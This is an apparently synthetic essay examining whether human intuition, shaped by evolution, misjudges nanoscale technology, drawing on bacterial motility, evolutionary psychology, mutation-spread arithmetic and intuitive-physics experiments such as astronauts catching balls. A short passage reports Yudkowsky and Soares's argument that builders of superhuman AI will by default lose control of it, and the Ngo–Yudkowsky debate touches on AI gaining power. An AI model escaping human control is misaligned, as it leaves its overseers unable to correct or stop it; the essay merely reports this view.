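# Why human intuition may fail in unfamiliar technologies such as nanotechnology

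## The claim and the terms it uses

People's quick judgements about how things move, fall and stick work well for the objects they see and handle every day. Several scientists and philosophers have argued that these judgements become unreliable for technologies that work at very different sizes, speeds or levels of complexity. Nanotechnology, the engineering of matter at the scale of molecules, is a good test of that idea because forces, motion and chance all behave differently at that scale.

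A first example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which lives in the human gut. It is about two thousandths of a millimetre long and swims by turning a thin helical tail. When the tail stops, the bacterium halts almost at once. In *Life at Low Reynolds Number*, the physicist Purcell (1977) calculated that it coasts for less than the width of an atom. A person who reasons from boats will expect it to glide a little, because a rowing boat glides for several lengths after its crew stops rowing. Purcell told his listeners that these organisms live in a world quite different from the one in which people developed their intuitions. He had not surveyed anyone's expectations, but he expected to surprise his audience of physicists.

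The argument that leads from such examples to a worry about technology has four steps:

1. Natural selection tuned the human brain to a limited range of conditions: objects of middling size, moderate speeds, small numbers, and spans of time no longer than a life.
2. Some technologies work outside that range.
3. Intuition misleads people who rely on it there.
4. People therefore forecast such technologies badly and oversee them badly, oversight being their ability to check a technical design and to stop or correct it before it does harm.

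A person can accept some of these steps and reject others. Purcell did not mention evolution in his remark about the world in which people developed their intuitions, and a child may simply learn to expect gliding by playing with boats in a bath. If so, intuition could still mislead at small scales even though natural selection had little to do with it, and it would probably be easier to retrain.

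A judgement about something outside the familiar range can still be right, even when the reasoning behind it is wrong. Purcell asked his audience to imagine a corkscrew turning slowly in a fluid as thick as molasses, and warned them that their ideas about pushing water backwards did not apply. He then admitted that the corkscrew does travel in the direction those ideas predict. An engineer who relied on them would guess correctly by luck and become more confident in a faulty method.

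The last step depends on how forecasters and engineers work. Purcell used the viscosity of water and the size and speed of the cell to calculate how far the bacterium coasts. If people who judge a new technology also calculate and test, faulty intuition may do little harm. It matters more when they have no time to calculate, no agreed method, or no device to test, and at the start of a project, when somebody has to decide which calculations are worth doing.

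### Intuition and evolutionary mismatch

Intuition is fast judgement made without deliberate calculation. It may be inborn or learned. A chess master's feeling that a position is lost, for example, is a learned intuition. Intuitive physics is the part of intuition made up of people's everyday, mostly untaught expectations about how objects move, fall, stick and collide.

Fast judgements often work by substitution, in which people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (Sotala, 2012) gives the example of people who are asked how much a company will have grown in five years, and who tend to answer how fast it has been growing so far. This shortcut often works, but it leaves out any reason why the growth might stop, and people have to make a deliberate effort to consider such reasons.

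Evolutionary mismatch, a narrower idea, occurs when a trait that served well in the ancestral environment serves badly in a new one. The ancestral environment is the set of conditions under which most human brain evolution took place, chiefly foraging in small groups. A common example of mismatch is the taste for sugar and fat, which led foragers to scarce sources of energy but harms people who live where food is plentiful.

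Intuition about molecules fits this pattern only loosely. Molecules have always existed, but foragers never had to make decisions about individual ones. People have only recently begun trying to build with them, and they bring judgement suited to stones and water. Some errors may also have a cause other than mismatch. Sotala, a researcher who writes about artificial minds, notes that many human biases look like shortcuts that fail in a modern environment, but also like the best a brain can do with limited computing resources. He cites findings that people with higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, which suggests that limited resources explain at least part of the problem.

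The best-known name for the range of scales that human intuition suits is "Middle World", which the evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins used in a 2005 talk, transcribed as *Richard Dawkins on our queer universe*. It refers to the medium-sized surroundings in which human bodies have to find their way, far larger than atoms and far smaller than galaxies. A rock is mostly empty space, but it feels solid because hands cannot pass through it and a notion of solidity helps people get about. Dawkins suggested that people would probably perceive rocks as full of gaps if their ancestors had needed to navigate among atoms, and would find Einstein's theories easier to understand if their ancestors had travelled at close to the speed of light.

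Dawkins made the point more generally in a lecture the next year. According to the McGill Reporter's *Strange science in the middle world*, he argued that natural selection has equipped people to suppose what they need to suppose. In a book from the same period, he extended the idea to chance, arguing that a person in Middle World could safely treat the very improbable as impossible. The most vivid parts of this account concern brains that never existed, so no experiment can check them directly, and the case for it has to rest on how actual brains perform.

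The cognitive psychologist Steven Pinker starts from a similar premise, that the mind evolved to solve the problems foragers faced, but adds that people apply those old abilities to new subjects by using metaphors and combining ideas.

### Three versions of the claim

A person who says that human intuition fails in nanotechnology may mean one of three things, and the evidence differs for each.

The novice version of the claim is that untrained people misjudge unfamiliar domains. Psychologists can test this by asking people to predict what will happen to an object and comparing their answers with the physics. Most of these studies use balls, ropes and liquids of ordinary size, so they bear on nanotechnology only indirectly. The novice version also has modest consequences, because untrained people are not hired to design molecular machines, although they do vote on research budgets, buy shares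 and sit on committees.

In the expert version of the claim, trained physicists, chemists and engineers also misjudge what happens at unfamiliar scales. The evidence has to come from comparing what experts believed with what turned out to be true, and the bacterium's tail is a good example. Purcell recalled that when the fluid dynamicist Geoffrey Taylor worked on swimming microbes around 1951, nearly everyone had convinced themselves that the tail waves from side to side. A rotating tail would need a rotary joint where it meets the cell, which seemed too much to expect of a bacterium. Taylor built a working model in which a rubber-band motor turned a helix inside rubber tubing. He fixed the tubing to the body so that the tail would wave as biologists thought it did.

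In the 1970s the biophysicist Howard Berg argued that the tail must rotate after all. Within a year Silverman and Simon, at the University of California in San Diego, settled the question with mutant bacteria that grow only the stub to which a tail would attach. When they used antibodies to glue the stub to a microscope slide, the whole cell body turned at a steady rate, which showed that the bacterium had a motor.

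Purcell's intuition failed too. He expected a helix made of flat ribbon, like a Slinky toy, to turn more as it sank than one made of round wire, so he built one and measured it in a tank of corn syrup. It turned no more than the wire helix, and he said that he did not really understand why.

These cases support a moderate form of the expert version, in which training leaves some false expectations in place and experts need tests to find them. The experts were wrong about the tail for some twenty years, but their mistake came at least partly from a sensible inference, since nobody had seen a rotary joint in a living thing. Intuition about how larger objects move explains only part of the mistake, if any. Both mistakes were corrected quickly once somebody ran the right experiment.

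A failure of imagination supports the expert version of the claim only if it leads to a wrong prediction or a bad design. In *Noumenal Technology* (2005), the philosopher Alfred Nordmann argues that in some nanotechnologies, technical control goes beyond what people can picture. His argument draws on Kant and does not appeal to evolution. He quotes the physicist Don Eigler, who admitted that he could not imagine a billionth of anything, even though he had spelled out "IBM" in single xenon atoms. Nordmann grants that scientists don't need such a picture, and his concern is responsibility for what a technology does.

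The species version goes much further and holds that human reasoning as a whole, even with its mathematics, instruments and division of labour, cannot cope with some domains. Its main proponents write about artificial intelligence. Sotala (2010), in *From Mostly Harmless to Civilization-Threatening*, suggests that a machine able to visualise 10,000 dimensions might think thoughts that people literally cannot think, and so devise strategies that people never could.

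Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed something similar for software. Sotala reports his idea of a "codic cortex", a part of an artificial mind that would perceive program code as directly as the visual cortex perceives objects, and would immediately recognise that two differently written programs do the same thing. The proposal fits the view in Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), adopted from the evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, that general intelligence consists of many interdependent specialised processes. He has a practical reason to care about human limits, because he argues in a book with Nate Soares, described in AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it.

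These proposals make it plausible that another kind of mind could do better than people in some domains, but they do not establish that people cannot cope. Programmers write working software without a codic cortex, and mathematicians prove theorems about 10,000-dimensional spaces that none of them can visualise. Sotala's later *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) makes the more guarded claim that AI might master domains that are "currently too hard for humans". People may eventually master such a domain with better tools or another generation of work, and it is difficult to see what observation would distinguish it from a domain that people can never master.

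Each version of the claim calls for a different remedy. If only novices go wrong, governments and investors can ask an expert. If experts also go wrong, governments and investors need calculations and tests that do not depend on anyone's sense of what is plausible. If some designs are beyond human reasoning, expert review alone cannot make them safe, however long it takes.

### What "nanotechnology" covers

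A nanometre (nm) is a billionth of a metre. A nanometre is to a metre roughly as a marble is to the Earth. By convention, the nanoscale runs from 1 to 100 nm, so most of the things in this table are outside it.

| Object | Approximate size |
|---|---|
| Human hair, thickness | 80,000 nm |
| Red blood cell, width | 7,000 nm |
| *E. coli* bacterium, length | 2,000 nm |
| Smallest bacteria, width | 200 nm |
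| Tail of *E. coli*, thickness | 13 nm |
| DNA double helix, width | 2 nm |
| Two bonded carbon atoms, distance between centres | 0.15 nm |

The bacterium that stops so abruptly is about twenty times too long to count as a nanoscale object, so intuition can fail at sizes well above a nanometre.

The word "nanotechnology" has three senses that matter for the argument. In commerce it mostly refers to nanostructured materials, which are ordinary products that contain very small particles or have finely structured surfaces. Manufacturers put silver nanoparticles into antibacterial coatings and carbon nanotubes into stain-resistant textiles. The engineers who develop such materials have to understand unfamiliar physics, but their customers handle a shirt or a tube of sunscreen. Nordmann exempts this kind from his argument for much the same reason, since people can ignore the tiny structure inside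 and still have a good enough idea of what the product does.

Biologists and chemists also use the word in connection with the molecular machines of living cells, such as the motor that turns a bacterium's tail and the enzymes that cut and join other molecules. These machines work amid thermal noise, the constant random motion of molecules and very small objects caused by heat. They are the best available evidence about what is possible at this scale, and they regularly surprise people who expect small machines to resemble large ones. They are weaker evidence about human ability, because evolution produced them without anyone having to understand them.

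The third sense, molecular manufacturing, is a proposal to build products with machines that place atoms or molecules at chosen positions. In a 1959 talk, the physicist Richard Feynman raised the possibility of arranging atoms directly. In 1986, the engineer K. Eric Drexler popularized the word "nanotechnology" with a book about "assemblers", machines that would build copies of themselves and almost anything else with atomic precision. His later technical designs used gears, bearings and motors, and he specified the position of every atom in the smaller parts.

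Researchers have carried out single steps of this kind. In 1999 Ho and Lee, at Cornell University, used the tip of a scanning tunnelling microscope to carry a carbon monoxide molecule to an iron atom on a silver surface, then bonded the two by applying a voltage. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, which would have to perform such operations reliably in enormous numbers.

The worry about intuition is most serious for molecular manufacturing. A manufacturer can test a coating, and a biologist can watch a bacterial motor turn, but people judging the prospects of an assembler have only calculation, partial experiments and analogies with familiar machines. Because a drawing of a molecular gear looks like an ordinary gear, enthusiasts may expect it to run smoothly, and sceptics may just as quickly assume that it will jam.

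## The evolutionary argument and its critics

The evolutionary argument rests on three premises. Natural selection builds specialised mental machinery only for certain kinds of problem, nanoscale engineering was not one of them, and too few generations have passed since people took it up for selection to have changed that. Each premise is fairly secure, but together they do not show that people must be bad at such engineering. People also read, drive cars and prove theorems, and natural selection prepared them for none of these.

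### What natural selection prepares a brain for

Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that natural selection can build mental machinery only for adaptive problems, which must meet two conditions. The problem must have come up repeatedly during a species' history, and solving it must have affected, however indirectly, how many offspring individuals had. Their main example is dung. Ancestors who found it appetising would have caught more diseases and left fewer children than those who avoided it, so disgust spread. Dung flies, whose larvae eat dung, are attracted to it.

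Nanoscale engineering fails both conditions, although very small things have always mattered to survival. Dung is dangerous mostly because of microbes, which foragers could not see. Selection tied disgust to its smell, which led people to avoid the microbes without knowing they existed. Foragers could act only on what they could see, smell and handle, so any useful change in their behaviour had to work through things of that size.

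Tooby and Cosmides (2015), in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology*, argue that the mind's machinery has to be specialised. They think a blank-slate mind could not have found food, chosen mates or raised children well enough. In their view, the human mind needed built-in concepts, and their candidates include object, number, animacy, snake and predator. Sotala supports specialisation with a point from computer science. Many problems are intractable in their general form, but a program can solve a special case quickly by exploiting its regularities.

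Cosmides and Tooby take the idea of "instinct blindness" from the psychologist William James. It means that people overlook their own instincts because these operate so effortlessly. If this is right, an engineer who feels sure that a molecular part will slide smoothly may not notice that the feeling comes from experience with much larger parts.

### How fast a useful mutation spreads

A simple calculation supports the third premise. Suppose people who carry a new mutation have 1 + *s* times as many children as everyone else. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then grows by a factor of 1 + *s* each generation. In a population of *N* people, the ratio starts at about 1 to *N* and has to reach about *N* to 1 before nearly everyone is a carrier, so it has to grow by a factor of about *N*². When *s* is small, this takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where ln is the natural logarithm.

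*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, considers a mutation with a 3 percent fitness advantage, which is very large for a single mutation. Such a mutation needs 768 generations to spread through a population of 100,000. The supplement also gives 2,763 generations for a population of a million, but its formula produces that number only if the advantage is 1 percent.

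| Population | Advantage | Generations | Years, at 25 per generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3% | 768 | 19,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 3% | 921 | 23,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1% | 2,763 | 69,000 |

Only about ten generations have passed since industrialisation began, and fewer than three since Feynman's talk about arranging atoms. In ten generations, a mutation that gives its carriers 3 percent more children turns three carriers into four. For a new mutation to spread through a population of 100,000 in that time, its carriers would have to leave ten times as many children as everyone else. Most new mutations with a 3 percent advantage are lost by chance, and only 6 percent spread through the population.

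These figures apply to a single new mutation, and variants that are already common can spread sooner. But a faculty as complex as vision depends on many genes, and selection acts only weakly on combinations that rarely occur. If a useful trait needs five genes and a tenth of the population carries each of them, only one person in 100,000 will have all five.

The shortage of time matters less than it may seem to, because selection would also require people who understand molecules to have larger families, and there is no sign that they do. Without that difference, another million years would not produce an inborn feel for molecules. Any skill people have in this area must therefore be a by-product of abilities that evolved for something else. But Cosmides and Tooby describe mathematics, driving and computer use in the same way, and people learn all three.

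### Wallace's puzzle and Pinker's answer

Alfred Russel Wallace, who discovered natural selection independently of Darwin, thought such by-products were impossible. He argued in 1870 that selection never gives a species more than it needs, so foragers should have brains only "a few degrees superior to that of an ape". But he considered their brains hardly inferior to a philosopher's, and he concluded that some higher intelligence had guided human evolution.

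Pinker, in *The cognitive niche* (2010), rejects that conclusion but thinks the puzzle deserves an answer, and he offers one in two parts. First, he argues that foraging demands far more thought than Wallace supposed. Plants and animals take many generations to evolve new defences such as poison, speed and armour, but people can get past those defences within a lifetime by working out causes and effects, sharing what they learn and acting together. The anthropologists John Tooby and Irven DeVore named this way of life the "cognitive niche".

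Pinker illustrates it with an armadillo hunt that the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon recorded among the Yanomamö of the Amazon. The hunters recognised an occupied burrow by the insects at its entrance. They lit crusts from old termite nests to fill it with smoke, watched where the smoke came out and sealed those exits. After they had dug several holes without finding the animal, one man pushed a knotted vine down the tunnel and twirled it while the others listened for the knot through the ground. He then laid the vine along the surface to mark the spot, and they dug straight down to the armadillo. They had used an improvised instrument and some geometry to find something they could not see, which is not so far from what a microscopist does.

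The second part of Pinker's answer is that people reuse concepts that evolved for space and force to think about subjects that involve neither. In English a messenger goes from Paris to Istanbul, an inheritance goes to Fred and a traffic light goes from green to red. Children extend this pattern in ways they cannot have heard from adults, as when one asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", which suggests that these expressions are not just dead figures of speech that speakers memorise. The reuse is helpful because the same logic applies. Just as an object that has moved is no longer where it was, a variable that has changed no longer has its old value. A mind that has concepts for position and force, and can combine them without limit, has much of what it needs for science.

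This answer explains how brains that evolved for foraging can do chemistry. It also gives a reason to expect mistakes, because some features of a borrowed concept do not fit the new subject. In *The brain's versatile toolbox*, Pinker (1997) writes that chemistry students learn to think of a substance as a collection of "tiny, bouncy, sticky objects". That picture correctly suggests that molecules are separate things that collide and stick together, but it also suggests that they will settle down, as a dropped ball does, when in fact thermal noise keeps them moving. Pinker accepts that modern science often requires people to switch off part of the intuition from which it grew.

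He does not say how to tell in advance which part to switch off, and the history of the bacterial tail shows that this is difficult. Biologists in the 1950s went wrong by being too reluctant to borrow the idea of a motor with a rotating shaft. An untutored belief can even be right in an unfamiliar setting when it is wrong in a more familiar one. The idea that things stop unless something keeps pushing them is false for a puck on an air table, but it describes a swimming bacterium quite well. The theory predicts that borrowed ideas will sometimes fail, but we can only find out which ones by working through the physics.

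### A sense built for code, or for molecules

Yudkowsky's "codic cortex", an imagined part of an artificial mind that would perceive program code directly, is one way to think about what people lack. Sotala explains it by starting with colour vision. A blue cup reflects different light under a yellow lamp than under a red one, yet people see it as blue under both because the visual system picks out what stays the same. A designer of a codic cortex would similarly look for features that stay the same between different pieces of code.

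Sotala gives the example of the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. A recursive program computes a number by calling itself to compute the two earlier ones, while an iterative program uses a loop to compute the numbers in order. The two programs look different, and a programmer has to trace through them to discover that they give the same results. A mind with a codic cortex would see that they match, much as people see that the cup is still blue.

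The same idea extends to molecules, although Sotala calls such new senses speculative. A mind with a molecular sense might recognise a long, floppy molecule as a single thing even as thermal motion changes its shape. It might see at once that two molecules with different atoms would fit the same pocket in a protein, or that a proposed gear would stick to its neighbour. Chemists can often answer such questions, but their calculations and experiments take time. A designer with a molecular sense could discard thousands of bad ideas before calculating anything.

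The philosopher Nick Bostrom contrasts seeing with geometry in a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014), reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Seeing a room takes an enormous amount of computation, yet it feels easy and a geometry exercise feels hard, because people have dedicated machinery only for seeing. They rely on "clunky general-purpose cognition" for engineering and programming. Bostrom adds that human working memory holds only four or five items at once, so a mind with a larger working memory might grasp directly some relationships that people have to calculate step by step.

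Even a codic cortex, though better suited to programs than our existing intuitions, would have limits. Mathematicians have proved that no procedure can decide, for every pair of programs, whether they do the same thing. Such a sense would therefore have to rely on patterns that are common in practice, and uncommon ones could fool it, just as optical illusions fool the eye.

### Doubts about specialised modules

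Many psychologists and philosophers doubt that the mind contains anything like the collection of specialised, inherited mechanisms that Tooby and Cosmides describe. The philosopher David Buller, one of the best-known critics, argues that much of the specialisation in adult brains comes from development, as a flexible cortex adapts to a child's surroundings, and that human evolution did not stop in the Stone Age. His second point applies to some extent to farming, which began about 400 generations ago, but hardly at all to nanotechnology.

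The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology* lists "untestability and story telling" among the standard objections to the field. This is a problem for the argument about molecules, because it is even easier to invent a reason why people lack an ability than a reason why they have one. Researchers also can't test the argument by comparing populations, because no population evolved while building things atom by atom.

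Sotala defends modules with a broad definition from the psychologists Clark Barrett and Robert Kurzban, who count anything that specialises in information with a certain structure. A module need not be fixed in detail by genes or confined to one part of the brain. They observe that even a very general rule of logic, the one that takes people from "if A then B" and "A" to "B", works only on information in that form. Sotala uses this point to answer critics who had cited animals that apply the same rules of learning to many subjects as apparent evidence against specialisation.

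This makes modules more plausible, but it weakens the case for pessimism about nanotechnology. If experience can produce a module, people may be able to acquire one that they did not evolve. Reading is an example. Writing is only a few thousand years old, and for most of that time few people could read, yet a practised reader recognises a word at a glance and finds it hard not to.

*Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* proposes that humans developed reading, writing and mathematics from a mind much like a chimpanzee's, with only small changes to social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. It attributes the rest to surroundings that people have organised for learning and that each generation inherits from its ancestors. On this account, better teaching and better instruments could give people an intuition for how molecules behave, without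 any genetic change.

### General learners and universal explainers

Quintin Pope, who studies how AI systems acquire their values, has made a similar case from the results of machine learning. He argues that evolution gave people a general learning process and only biased it towards the skills that foragers needed. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, was created for text, but it can also learn to recognise images, process sound and play games with almost no modification. Pope thinks brains are similarly general. When a person loses one of the senses, the brain reuses the idle regions, and the main difference between human brains and those of other primates is probably their size.

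One artificial design has succeeded across many subjects, which shows that a general learner is possible, and brains rewire after blindness or deafness, which shows that they have some of that flexibility. Neither finding shows that a brain learns every subject equally easily. Pope himself says that image models and language models differ mostly in their data. A child gets years of data about cups, stairs and bathwater, and none about single molecules. Even a perfectly general learner with that data would expect small things to behave like large ones.

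The evolutionary account and the general-learner account predict many of the same mistakes in beginners. They imply different remedies, since learned expectations should be easier to retrain than inborn ones. Pope points out that people deliberately seek different experience whenever they read a book on an unfamiliar subject or run an experiment.

The physicist David Deutsch goes further, holding that people are universal explainers, able to understand anything that can be understood. A universal computer can run any program, given enough time and memory, and in his view a person with paper, machines and patience can follow any explanation in much the same way. If so, other minds might think faster or remember more, but none could understand something that people never could. Deutsch considers the claim that some part of nature lies beyond human reason little better than an appeal to the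 supernatural.

If Deutsch is right, the species version of the claim is false. He may be right, but the comparison with computers does not prove it, because a person could carry out every step of a protein simulation by hand and still not know why the protein folded as it did. His view is also compatible with failures of intuition. People may be able to understand anything eventually and still guess badly today, and a committee may have to decide whether to fund a molecular factory before anyone understands the technology well.

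### From handaxes to theorems

In 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo and Yudkowsky debated how much human evolution can reveal about the abilities of machines. Both accepted that humans can prove theorems even though their ancestors gained nothing from doing so. Yudkowsky thought this showed how much proving theorems has in common with the tasks those ancestors faced. In his view, people prove theorems with abilities their ancestors used for chipping handaxes and dealing with one another, so a machine that learned to prove theorems might be able to apply the same abilities to tools and people. Ngo stressed how little natural selection had adapted human brains for science. He expected that a machine could reach Einstein's level in science well before it was equally good at gaining power, which is closer to what human brains evolved to do.

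In a later written exchange, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Ngo thinks the basic workings of the brain are unlikely to have changed much after the two lineages separated, because the brains are so similar and the time was short. He attributes most of the gap to cumulative culture and a range of small adaptations that directed an existing general intelligence towards learning useful skills. Yudkowsky claimed to have a more detailed explanation, but readers cannot judge it because he declined to give it. He thinks publishing a correct list of what current AI systems lack would help people build dangerous ones.

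People's ability to prove theorems is weaker evidence than either man's argument needs. Only creatures that could do mathematics would debate where the ability came from, so the debaters were bound to find that some ancestral skills carry over to mathematics. This does not show that such skills carry over easily or to every subject. Most people find proofs hard, and even the best mathematicians need years of training.

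Yudkowsky himself was comfortable with the idea of a machine proving the Riemann hypothesis, an unsolved conjecture about prime numbers, before AI became catastrophically dangerous. He was much less comfortable with a machine that could design nanomachinery for protein-based factories to build, and he called the two "legitimately different orders of problem". On this view, success in mathematics is a poor guide to success with molecules. A molecular design has to work in a real fluid at a real temperature, whereas a proof can be checked without a physical experiment.

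The evolutionary argument therefore makes it likely that people are worse at judging molecules than at judging stones, and worse than a mind with a suitable sense would be. It does not show that they cannot judge molecules. People have a similar handicap in chess, a skill natural selection never rewarded, yet they worked out a deep theory of the game. In 1997 Pinker could still joke that the brain lets people play "almost as well as a computer". Computers now play far better than people, but people also understand chess better than ever.

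Natural selection did not adapt human intuition to either chess or molecular engineering, so evolution cannot explain why people have learned to judge chess so much better. A chess player finds out within hours whether a judgement was sound, while someone who judged the prospects of a general-purpose assembler in 1986 still does not know whether they were right.

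## What experiments show about everyday physical intuition

Everyone whose physical intuition psychologists have measured grew up under Earth's gravity, so experiments in weightlessness are a good way to test that intuition under different conditions. In 2001, the neuroscientist Joseph McIntyre and his colleagues reported that astronauts catching a ball in orbit timed their movements as if gravity were still speeding it up.

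### Catching a ball in orbit

Astronauts on the Neurolab space shuttle mission had to catch a 400-gram ball launched downwards at 0.7, 1.7 or 2.7 metres per second from 1.6 metres above the outstretched hand, as Faint explains in *Does the brain model Newton's laws?* (2001). On Earth, the ball covers a distance of *vt* + ½*gt*² in a time *t*, where *v* is its launch speed and *g* is 9.8 metres per second squared. In orbit, it keeps its launch speed and covers only *vt*, so it arrives much later.

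| Launch speed | Arrival on Earth | Arrival in orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 m/s | 0.50 s | 2.29 s |
| 1.7 m/s | 0.42 s | 0.94 s |
| 2.7 m/s | 0.36 s | 0.59 s |

On Earth, people began to rotate the forearm about 0.2 seconds before the ball reached the hand. An astronaut who saw the speed of the slowest ball correctly but assumed it would accelerate as it would on Earth would judge it to be 0.2 seconds away when it was 34 centimetres above the hand. In orbit, the ball would actually take almost half a second to arrive from there.

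The astronauts did move too early. *Gravity as a Strong Prior* (Jörges and López-Moliner, 2017) describes how the astronauts started to rotate the forearm, reversed the movement, and caught the ball with the arm at a different angle from the one they used on Earth. They never missed, but only because the task's design made catching easy. McIntyre's team tested them on the third, ninth and fifteenth days of the flight. The false start shrank and the movements became smoother, but the astronauts were still moving too early on the fifteenth day.

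People judge constant speeds well, so poor eyesight for moving objects does not explain the astronauts' mistake. *Visual gravitational motion and the vestibular system in humans* notes that people have no trouble intercepting things that move sideways at a constant speed, and therefore attributes the mistake to a built-up assumption that descending objects accelerate. McIntyre's team thought the cabin might have sustained this assumption, since it had a floor, a ceiling and overhead lights, and the astronauts mostly floated "upright". As of 2017, nobody had repeated the catching test in space.

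### Gravity as a fixed expectation

Jörges and López-Moliner explain the slow adaptation with Bayesian statistics, a method for combining a person's expectations with sensory evidence. Each source counts in proportion to its precision, which is one divided by its variance. For example, if a person's expectation of Earth gravity is nine times as precise as their sensory evidence, they will act in orbit as if gravity had 90 percent of its usual strength. A "strong prior" is an expectation so precise that contrary evidence hardly shifts it. Jörges and López-Moliner think people acquire a strong prior for Earth gravity through years of experience with falling things.

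Experiments by Myrka Zago, Francesco Lacquaniti and colleagues support this account. People watched an image of a ball descend a screen and had to punch a real ball as it came out underneath. When the image moved at a constant speed, they punched too early. They improved within five or six attempts and then stopped improving, though their timing was still worse than with normal gravity. Their timing for normally accelerating balls stayed just as good, so they probably still expected balls to accelerate. They seem to have waited until the last possible moment, about an eighth of a second before contact, which left less time for the false expectation to throw off their timing.

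Robin Baurès and colleagues objected that the real ball fell faster than its image. At the slowest setting, people had 24 milliseconds to hit a ball whose image suggested they had 214. At the fastest setting, the two times nearly matched, but people still punched too early.

People may find it easier to set aside their assumptions about gravity when they think about it deliberately. Gravano, Lacquaniti and Zago (2021) asked astronauts to throw an imaginary ball against a wall or ceiling and catch it on the rebound. Even before the flight, the astronauts moved differently when they imagined weightlessness, and they adjusted further in space. Neuroscience News' *Why the Brain Can’t Forget Earth’s Gravity in Space* describes work by Philippe Lefèvre and colleagues, who found that astronauts also gradually adjusted how they held objects, although predictions based on Earth's gravity lingered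 for a long time.

### Curved tubes and dropped balls

The astronauts had to time a movement while the ball was on its way. Around 1980, the cognitive psychologist Michael McCloskey instead gave college students problems on paper, and they made a different kind of mistake. He showed them a diagram of a curved tube lying flat and asked them to draw the path of a ball after it left the tube. The ball goes straight because nothing pushes it sideways any longer. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Naive physics*, 33 percent of the students drew a curved path for a C-shaped tube, and 51 percent did for a spiral. For a ball whirling on a string that broke, 30 percent predicted that it would continue to curve.

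Some of the students explained that the tube had given the ball a curving "momentum", which would eventually run out. Medieval scholars held a similar theory and called this internal push "impetus". A ball dropped by someone who is walking keeps the walker's forward speed and lands ahead of the point where it was released, but many people believe it will fall straight down.

People judge an object's path more accurately when they can see it move or handle it. Kaiser, Proffitt and Anderson (1985), in *Judgments of natural and anomalous trajectories*, found that adults picked out the correct path more often when they watched the ball move than when they looked at still pictures. *The Motor System Does Not Use a Curvilinear Impetus Belief* reports that people were also more accurate when they had to catch an actual ball as it came out of the tube. People even draw the path correctly if the experimenter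 describes the tube as a garden hose with water coming out of it.

Some psychologists conclude that the mistakes have little practical importance. *Invariant representations in abstract concept grounding* attributes them to the demands of the experiments, or to habits that work well in ordinary life, and calls people's physical predictions nearly optimal for most purposes. This is a fair defence of intuition about balls, but it is less reassuring about molecular machines, because a person judging a proposed design usually has only a drawing and cannot physically interact with the machine.

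### Mental simulation and its limits

In 2013 Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum emphasised how good everyday intuition is. They suggested that people have an "intuitive physics engine", which works much like the software that moves objects in a video game. A person who looks at a tower of blocks forms a rough model of it and imagines what happens next several times, each time with slightly different guesses about where each block is. If the tower falls in most of these runs, the person judges that it will probably fall. *Life and Understanding* notes that the researchers built their model from a library of equations for rigid objects, but kept only elementary rules and crude approximations.

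Noisy simulations of this kind match people's predictions in many tasks, and simplified ones can reproduce some of people's mistakes. If people do predict motion this way, they could misjudge a molecular machine without noticing, because they would imagine its parts moving with the weight and friction of everyday objects.

Ethan Ludwin-Peery and colleagues found a mistake that full simulation cannot easily explain. In *Broken physics* (2020), they showed people videos of physical scenes and asked how likely it was that one event would happen, or that two would happen together. The 60 people in the first experiment consistently rated the pair as more likely than one of the two events alone. Someone who imagined the scene many times and counted the outcomes would not make this mistake. If a ball hits a block in 12 of 20 imagined runs, then the ball hits the block and the block falls in at most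 12. A second experiment, with 180 people, ruled out several other explanations.

The same group also reported, in *Limits on Simulation Approaches in Intuitive Physics* (2021), that people often lost track of which object was which and sometimes put the events they predicted in the wrong order. A simulation that runs forward in time should avoid both errors.

Defenders of mental simulation replied that people imagine only part of a scene. *Partial mental simulation explains fallacies in physical reasoning* proposes that, to save effort, people simulate the motion of only the objects that seem relevant, and reports that this model fits the errors about pairs of events very well. *A Generalization Test of Conjunction Errors in Physical Reasoning* found these errors in some new tasks but not in others.

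Recent work tends to combine the two ideas. *A simulation-heuristics dual-process model for intuitive physics* (2025) proposes that people simulate some situations and use shortcuts for others, and notes that simulation explains their behaviour least well in demanding or unfamiliar conditions. Uddenberg, Kwak and Scholl (2026), in *Reconstructing mental representations of block towers*, report that people's visual memory of a tower is biased towards stability, which may mean that a simulation starts from an inaccurate picture.

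### Whether training removes the errors

Most of these studies tested students or the general public. The expert version of the claim needs evidence that errors survive training, and the best-known evidence comes from the psychologist Andrew Shtulman. Shtulman and Harrington (2016), in *Tensions Between Science and Intuition Across the Lifespan*, asked people to judge 200 statements as true or false as quickly as they could. The statements covered ten subjects, including mechanics, matter, heat and evolution. Half of them agreed with intuition and half did not, as in these examples about matter:

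| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| **Seems true** | A log can be cut in half | A shadow can be cut in half |
| **Seems false** | A grain of sand can be cut in half | An idea can be cut in half |

The researchers tested 104 students with an average age of about 20, and 48 adults with an average age of 65. When a statement conflicted with intuition, the error rate was 18 percentage points higher for the students and 16 points higher for the older adults. Both groups also took longer to answer these statements correctly. Although the older adults had had four more decades to get used to the science, their average delay was longer, at 0.69 seconds compared with 0.36 seconds for the students.

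The increase with age may partly reflect slower responses overall. Older adults took about a quarter longer even on statements that agreed with intuition, and the same slowing would stretch a delay of 0.36 seconds to about 0.46. Fractions, where the older adults' delay was more than two seconds, also account for over a third of the difference between the age groups. In mechanics, the subject closest to McCloskey's problems, the students' delay was only a tenth of a second.

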